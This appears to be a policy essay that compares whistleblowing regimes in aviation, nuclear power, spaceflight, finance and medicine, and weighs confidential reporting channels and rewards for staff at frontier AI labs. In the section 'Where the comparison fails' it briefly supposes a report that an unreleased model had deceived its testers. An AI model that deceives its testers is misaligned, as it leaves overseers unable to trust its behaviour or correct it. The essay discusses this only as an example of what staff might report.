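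In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew descended too early. Pilots at another airline had nearly made the same mistake weeks before. They told their company, but it had no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines, as NASA (2021) recounts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such incidents but realised that they would not trust the agency that could punish them. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from an association of private pilots, explains that it therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it. It works like this:

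1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes an unsafe event or a hazard. Reporting is voluntary.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and can contact the person for more detail. NASA has no power to discipline anyone in civil aviation.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no record of who it was.
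4. Analysts remove other identifying details, alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and add selected reports to a public database.
5. If the FAA learns from another source that the reporter broke a rule, it can record the violation but will usually waive the penalty. The returned slip proves that the person reported it.

The FAA grants this immunity only to people who file a report within 10 days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and not criminal, according to *These are the times for all good pilots*, by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions. The FAA can still penalise someone whose case involves an accident or a lack of competence, or who has committed another violation in the past five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

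At first the system received about 400 reports a month. By 2023 it was receiving 8,841 a month, according to NASA, and *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, now reports more than 10,000 a month and more than 2.3 million in total. Pilots file partly to protect themselves, because the designers intended filing to benefit a pilot who thinks she may have broken a rule. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, and nobody verifies most of them.

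A pilot who reports through NASA's system can usually keep both her job and her colleagues' trust, because nobody at the airline has to know she reported. But she gives up any say over the result, and NASA can't order an airline to do anything. The system is also much better at collecting reports of honest mistakes than at exposing managers, because a report of deliberate wrongdoing at one company loses much of its force once NASA has removed the identifying details.

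### AIR21 and Boeing

The aviation reporting system tries to keep employers from learning who spoke. A worker who accuses her own company by name has to rely instead on a law called AIR21, which Congress passed in 2000 and explicitly extended to aircraft manufacturers in 2020. It protects staff who tell their employer or the federal government about a suspected breach of FAA rules or other federal law on aviation safety. If the company retaliates, the worker has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her.

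Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found that Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, had urged Boeing before the first crash to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but Boeing kept production going. The committee also published a 2016 company survey of the Boeing employees who check aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. Of those who answered, 39% had seen possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

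Boeing then changed how it managed these employees. An expert panel convened by the FAA concluded in 2024 that the new arrangement was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly through pay and the ranking that decides whom to lay off first. The next year the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these employees to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The fine for this and other violations was $3.1 million, a trivial sum for Boeing. The company paid it without announcing it, according to *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026).

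AIR21 cases can also be very slow. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina factory, said the company had forced him out for reporting defects. The FAA confirmed part of his account, finding that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 faulty parts. He filed his AIR21 complaint in January 2017 and was still giving evidence in the case when he died by suicide in March 2024.

A manager at Wisk Aero, Boeing's pilotless air taxi subsidiary, alleges that the company cut software testing required by the FAA to meet a deadline and fired him after he reported this internally (Popa, 2026, *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*). The US transport department's inspector general is examining how well the FAA supervises Boeing and other manufacturers (airliners.de, *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*).

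Boeing's staff had a powerful regulator, detailed standards, a confidential reporting system and, in most cases, legal protection from retaliation. Their reports still failed to bring changes when those changes would have delayed deliveries. This is a discouraging precedent for AI labs, where people often worry most about the speed of development.

### Challenger

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, already knew whom to tell about his concerns. He was an expert on the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints, and from 1985 he warned that the joints could fail in cold weather. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, with record cold forecast, he and four other engineers argued against launching, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012).

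Thiokol at first recommended delaying the launch. NASA officials objected during a telephone conference, and Thiokol's managers conferred privately. One of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager. The managers reversed the recommendation, and the next morning the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

Boisjoly could not prove that the seals would fail. He later testified that the engineers had to show beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, although NASA normally required them to show that it was safe. A presidential commission later found that every launch below 61°F had damaged a seal, compared with 4 of 21 warmer launches, but nobody had shown this comparison to the people deciding whether to launch. An employee preparing for a release meeting at an AI lab could ask beforehand which side has to prove its case, and compare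 the worrying test results with the reassuring ones.

The commission, in a report quoted in Hackaday's *Allan McDonald's Legacy and the Ethics of Decision Making* (2021), blamed "a conflict between engineering data and management judgments" and a structure that let safety problems bypass key managers. But better access would not have helped Boisjoly, who told a reporter in 1987 that the engineers had spoken to "the people who had the power to stop that launch", according to New Hampshire Public Radio.

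After Boisjoly testified, Thiokol gave him the title of seal redesign coordinator. He later wrote that a company president had secretly ordered staff to keep him away from NASA, and that he was "isolated from the main redesign effort". Allan McDonald, the manager who had refused to approve the launch, also testified and lost his role. "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job," he said in testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. Thiokol called the changes a reorganisation, but the commission's chairman thought the company had punished both men.

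After a congressman proposed barring Thiokol from future NASA contracts, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the boosters. Boisjoly suffered from depression and severe headaches, lost lawsuits against Thiokol and NASA, and was ostracised. He spent his last years lecturing on workplace ethics, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*. McDonald is a rare example of a whistleblower who regained his influence, and he did so because Thiokol's main customer was the government.

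NASA later set up its own confidential reporting system for staff and contractors. Even so, in 2003 its managers turned down engineers' requests for images of possible damage to the shuttle Columbia, which broke up as it returned to Earth. Investigators concluded that NASA's culture contributed as much to the accident as the piece of foam that had struck the wing.

### How AI labs compare

| | Nuclear power | Civil aviation | Space shuttle, 1986 | Frontier AI |
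|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator able to stop operations | Yes | Yes | No, NASA oversaw itself | Not clearly in the US; partly in the EU |
| Agreed technical standards | Detailed | Detailed | Yes, but managers waived some | Mostly the companies' own |
| Neutral body to receive reports | No, the NRC also enforces the rules | Yes, NASA | No | No |
| Other employers for those who leave | Few | Some | Few | Several |

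The power to stop operations seems to matter most. A reactor in the NRC's lowest performance category has to shut down, according to NucNet, and Millstone's owner reformed its treatment of workers only when it needed permission to restart. The European Union can make a company withdraw an AI model from the EU market, while no American agency clearly has the power to halt an unsafe training run. But Boeing and Challenger show that this power is not enough if the people who hold it share the company's wish to stay on schedule.

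Standards let an employee report a specific violation. Galatis could compare the heat in the pool with the figure in the safety study, whereas a researcher at an AI lab often has to persuade people that a test result is alarming. A lab's published safety framework could provide such a standard if it set numerical limits, such as a test score above which the lab may not release a model.

NASA's role in aviation has no real equivalent in AI. METR and the other embedded evaluators come closest, but the labs choose them and control their access. A neutral body would need secure funding from outside the labs and a law allowing staff to send it confidential material, and it could not have the power to punish.

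AI staff are better off than nuclear workers in one respect, because they can usually find work elsewhere. Donald Del Core, a Millstone technician fired in 1991 after raising safety concerns, applied for more than 250 jobs and never worked in the nuclear industry again. Several signers of the Right to Warn letter now work at frontier labs. Lab staff should therefore be more willing than nuclear workers to speak up, as long as they leak no secrets.

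### Where the comparison fails

Aviation has thousands of similar aircraft making similar flights, so NASA can remove identifying details from a report and still leave a useful lesson. Only a few labs train frontier models, so a report that an unreleased model had deceived its testers would point to a handful of companies, and perhaps to a team of five. The NRC faces a milder version of this problem. It does not publish figures for most small licensees because those employers could more easily work out who had complained.

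Immunity would not transfer directly either. The FAA can offer it because it has the power to suspend pilots' licences. AI researchers have no such licence, and they fear their employer more than they fear the government. The nearest equivalent would be a law that stopped a lab from suing or dismissing anyone for sending a report to the neutral body, even if the report contained trade secrets.

AI labs also compete differently from nuclear plants. When Millstone closed, its owner had to buy electricity from others, but no rival used the time to build a more dangerous reactor. An AI lab that pauses may fall behind one that does not. The nuclear and aviation systems were not designed to restrain a race between companies, so copying them would do little for an employee whose main fear is that race.

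Nuclear engineers and pilots also know a lot about how their machines fail, often because earlier failures killed people. Nobody has seen the catastrophe that some lab staff fear, and models change faster than a regulator can write rules about them. But labs have smaller incidents, and staff sometimes foresee them, as two OpenAI employees reportedly did before the break-in at Hugging Face. People would not have to agree on the chance of human extinction to use a confidential system that passed such warnings to every lab and to the government.

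## Whether rewards and job security bring more reports

A confidential system for warnings about AI would work only if employees chose to use it. Governments have tried to encourage reporting in other fields by paying people who report and making it less harmful to lose a job. Researchers have measured the results best in finance and medicine, where they can count tips, lawsuits and penalties. Most of the evidence concerns fraud, which is usually easier to prove than a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

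### How the SEC pays for tips

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers under the Dodd-Frank Act. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of what the agency collects if she volunteers original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. She gets nothing if she comes forward only after investigators have asked her about the matter, or if they never use her tip. Reporting inside the company first can raise her share, while an unreasonable delay or taking part in the fraud can lower it.

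The SEC must generally keep secret anything that could identify a whistleblower, though it may have to disclose some of this information in court. If she reports through a lawyer, she can also hide her name from the agency until it is time to pay her. This secrecy would suit an employee who wants to keep her influence.

The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. That year it paid 48 people and turned down 275. Leaving out the tips from those two people, it made roughly one award for every 300 tips. This is only a rough guide to a whistleblower's chances, because most awards relate to tips from earlier years.

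| Fiscal year | People paid | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million |

The 2026 figures come from Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, and the 2023 figures from Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. An employee can't sensibly plan her finances around an award. A few people usually get most of the money. Wang found that by August 2026, three whistleblowers had received nearly 90% of that year's total so far. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of the fiscal year.

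### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act dates from 1863, when Congress wanted to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, describe how a case proceeds:

1. The whistleblower files a lawsuit under seal, so that the government knows about it but the company does not.
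2. The Department of Justice investigates. It starts with 60 days but can ask for more time, and most cases stay sealed for about two years.
3. The department decides whether to join the case, which it does about a quarter of the time. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone.
4. The court unseals the case, and the parties settle or go on to trial.
5. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower gets 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department joined, and 25% to 30% if it did not.

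An employee can keep her job and her place in meetings while the case is sealed, although managers may guess who sued once investigators ask for records. The court can dismiss the case if she discusses it publicly during that time, so a sealed lawsuit is a poor choice for someone who wants to warn people about a model that comes out next month.

### Whether rewards expose more fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Because they credited only whoever came first, they attributed Enron's exposure to *The Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition rather than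 to Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower.

In the same study, employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of frauds in other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees who report fraud there can often sue under the False Claims Act. Weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare, which counts against the worry that rewards mainly attract bad claims.

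This comparison can't establish that money made the difference. Hospital billing clerks may find fraud easier to notice than bank employees do. Dyck and colleagues found that neither regulation nor flatter management explained the gap, but hospitals differ from banks in many other ways. They also had no data on frauds that nobody discovered.

Dey and colleagues have better evidence about cause. They used three appeals court rulings that made whistleblower lawsuits more lucrative in only some parts of the United States. One, in 2002, allowed courts in several Midwestern states to award more than the damages alleged in the original complaint. Potential whistleblowers did not choose when these rulings came, so the researchers could compare the affected courts with the rest before and after each ruling. Their data covered 5,138 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012.

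The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Department of Justice investigated those cases for 36.5% longer, and the share it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with nothing to report, those shares should have fallen. Lawsuits did not drop in other courts, so whistleblowers had not just moved their cases to courts where they could get more money.

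A 6.9% increase is fairly small, but the rulings only enlarged a reward that could already reach millions of dollars. Introducing a reward where none existed might have a much larger effect, or a smaller one if the staff care little about money. Most of the lawsuits also failed, and fewer than 30% ended in a settlement.

Rewards may also discourage fraud before anyone reports it. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee that compared companies already subject to state reward laws with others, and concluded that such laws can help deter fraud. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) discusses a paper by Jetson Leder-Luis on misbilling of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. The paper found that whistleblower lawsuits saved Medicare several times what companies paid in settlements, because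 hospitals stopped billing that way. Such savings are much harder to measure for a danger that has never happened.

### When losing a job costs less

Making dismissal less painful also seems to bring more reports. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce how much a worker loses if she is fired. After an increase, employees sent regulators more complaints about workplace safety, and inspectors found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, for example because relations with staff were poor. This supports the idea that fear of dismissal had been keeping people quiet. Still, a state may raise benefits when its economy is changing in other ways that affect safety.

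This is especially relevant to AI because it concerns physical danger rather than fraud, and nobody paid the workers for reporting. But unemployment benefits would matter little to a researcher who could lose millions of dollars in unvested shares. A closer equivalent would be a contract that let her keep those shares if the company fired her for a protected disclosure.

Legal bans on retaliation may have less effect than they appear to. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing made workplaces safer only where employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. California's $10,000 fine for punishing an AI whistleblower seems unlikely to be strong enough by itself. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections had led employees to expose more fraud, but their data ended only two years after Congress passed the act.

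People also have to know that a scheme exists. Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees are often unaware of regulators' programmes or doubt that anyone will investigate. At least one AI employee did not know of any government channel, so advertising the existing ones might be a cheap way to get more reports.

### What happened to the people who reported fraud

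People who hear only about whistleblowers who won large awards will badly overestimate what reporting pays. Of the 17 employees Dyck and colleagues could identify, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Three of the employees who sued under the False Claims Act received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of five to ten years.

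Dey and colleagues tracked as many as 1,168 whistleblowers, many of whom lost their cases. More than a third said their employer had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. But among the 89 whose careers the researchers could trace online, the typical person found work within about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as the old one.

The researchers also compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues who had not reported. Ten years later, the whistleblowers' annual income was about $6,500, or 8.6%, lower. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 20 years. The researchers estimated income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so they could miss someone who lost half her salary but stayed in her house. The expected reward is also an average across a few people who got large payments and many who got nothing.

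Interviews suggest worse outcomes for whistleblowers. Bankhead (2010) describes a *New England Journal of Medicine* report based on interviews with more than two dozen healthcare whistleblowers, among whom divorce, financial ruin and poor health were common. Dey and colleagues, however, found no meaningful difference in divorce between whistleblowers and their colleagues. Their study is the better guide to divorce rates because it has a larger sample and a comparison group, but the public records it uses can't show how much people suffered during years of litigation.

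### Whether rewards weaken internal channels

Companies worry that an employee who could earn millions from a regulator will not bother to tell her manager. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had first complained inside the company. This is reassuring, but the data include only cases that became lawsuits, so they would miss part of the harm if rewards led some staff to skip an internal report that would have fixed the problem.

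Many whistleblowers report to outsiders because reporting internally has failed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How helping whistle-blowers could cut health-care costs*, hospital employee Elin Baklid-Kunz recalls repeatedly showing senior managers evidence of billing problems. "I just thought if I worked harder they would see how bad this was," she said. Her employer, Halifax Health in Florida, later paid $85 million to settle her lawsuit.

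Badly designed legal protection can do more than money to make employees report outside their company. Tips to the SEC rose in 2018, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (*SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*, 2018) attributed part of the increase to that year's Supreme Court ruling. Because the ruling limited Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report to the SEC, a careful lawyer would advise an employee not to report only to her manager.

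Companies have good reason to want internal reports. In 2020 Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published a study of more than a million reports that staff at listed American companies had made through NAVEX, the firm whose tool Anthropic uses. A substantial increase in reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over the following three years.

This does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since a well-run company may both encourage its staff to speak and break fewer laws. But it suggests a lab should not be embarrassed to publish a high number of internal reports. A sudden rise in complaints to a regulator, like the one at the St. Lucie nuclear plant, is more worrying because it may mean that staff have given up on their managers.

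### David Graham and Vioxx

Hardly any of this research measures influence, which many worried AI employees fear losing most. The case of David Graham, a scientist in the drug safety office of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is more informative about influence. No reward was available to him.

Graham led a study of 1.4 million patients' records which found that high doses of the painkiller Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease. He said managers pressed him in August 2004 to soften his conclusions. Merck, the drug's maker, withdrew it the next month, after a clinical trial confirmed the danger. In November Graham told a Senate committee that Vioxx might have caused between 88,000 and 139,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. He described the FDA as "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx" and named five other drugs that worried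 him.

Some of his superiors had already tried to discredit him by anonymously contacting the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that was advising him. But Graham kept his job and continued to take part in the FDA's most contested decisions. In 2010, six years after denouncing the agency on national television, he led a large study of the diabetes drug Avandia and argued at an FDA meeting that the drug should be taken off the market. The agency severely restricted it that September, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after experts re-examined a clinical trial.

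Graham's case shows that public criticism doesn't always end a person's influence, but it can't show how often influence survives. Graham had civil service protection, which an at-will employee at a lab lacks. He also had a powerful ally in Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the committee and now sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Merck had already withdrawn Vioxx, so few people could say he was imagining the danger, and other scientists could check his study.

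A lab researcher whose evidence concerns an unreleased model has none of these advantages. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also kept his job after speaking publicly, but he did not accuse his managers of suppressing his work.

Graham may also have had little influence to lose. His managers had resisted his conclusions for months, and speaking publicly gave him an audience they could not control. In 2005 the FDA created a board to oversee drug safety, and in 2007 Congress let the agency order new studies and changes to warning labels. Other scientists and legislators had also pressed for such changes, so Graham deserves only part of the credit.

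### Paying for warnings about AI

Some AI employees could already earn a reward. The SEC would pay for a tip that a lab had deceived its investors about safety, if the resulting penalty was large enough. The False Claims Act might apply if a lab lied to a federal agency about tests it had promised to run on a model. If the agency had paid $20 million for the model and a court found it worthless without those tests, the lab would owe $60 million. A whistleblower whose case the government joined would receive $9 million to $15 million of that.

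Neither scheme would pay for a warning that an honest company was about to release a dangerous model, because without a violation there is no penalty to share. Even a proven violation of California's frontier AI law brings a penalty of at most $1 million. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed that amount, so a scheme with the same threshold would pay nothing for a single violation.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how large penalties would need to be for awards to offset what an employee could lose. Suppose a researcher would lose $3 million in unvested shares if the company found out and dismissed her. She thinks she has a 20% chance of an award, which would be 20% of the penalty. Her expected reward is then 4% of the penalty, so she breaks even only if the penalty is $75 million. If the penalty is $1 million, her expected reward is $40,000. A longer-serving colleague with the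 same odds and $10 million at stake would need a penalty of $250 million.

The case for rewards is therefore strongest where the law is clear and the fines are large. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report illegal exports of advanced AI chips 10% to 30% of the fines. Shipping records can prove that a company broke export rules even if people disagree about how dangerous AI is. One of Julie Menin's bills in New York would also reward whistleblowers, but Grassley's bill would not.

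Rewards could also help recent recruits afford to speak up, who have less money to fall back on than early employees but may know just as much. Wang recalls that the Senate committee behind the SEC programme gave a similar reason for rewards, noting that whistleblowers often risk "career suicide". A reward does not restore anyone's influence, but it may help someone who stays silent mainly because she can't afford to lose her job.

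One objection to rewards is that an employee paid a share of the penalty could gain by waiting while the violation grows. Waiting would be much worse if the violation involved a dangerous model rather than overbilling. The SEC discourages this by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025, and a cap on awards would also help. The SEC also generally won't pay compliance staff for what they learn on the job until 120 days after they report it internally. Copying that rule for safety researchers would be a mistake, because a lab can train and release a new model in that time.

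False reports would probably be a bigger problem at AI labs than in finance, because experts may never agree on whether a model that did no harm was dangerous, whereas a court can eventually decide whether a hospital overcharged Medicare. A scheme that paid for frightening predictions would attract many of them, and officials would have to read them all. Two people sent the SEC 12,000 tips, which suggests how much work a few people can create.

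Rewards may also make a sincere warning less convincing. Companies would point out that the whistleblower stood to profit, and colleagues might become less willing to share worrying results with someone who could be paid for reporting them. In a 2010 survey experiment, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already felt a strong moral duty to report. Many lab employees who fear a catastrophe probably feel such a duty.

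When employees warn about future harm, it would make more sense to compensate them for what they lose than to pay them a share of a penalty. A fund independent of the labs could replace, up to a limit, the salary and unvested shares of anyone dismissed after reporting a specific danger in good faith. Employees would not have to prove a violation, and they would gain nothing by exaggerating or waiting. The fund would still have to decide whether the company had dismissed the employee because of the report. Companies would also have to pay for the fund through a levy or fee, which they would probably oppose.
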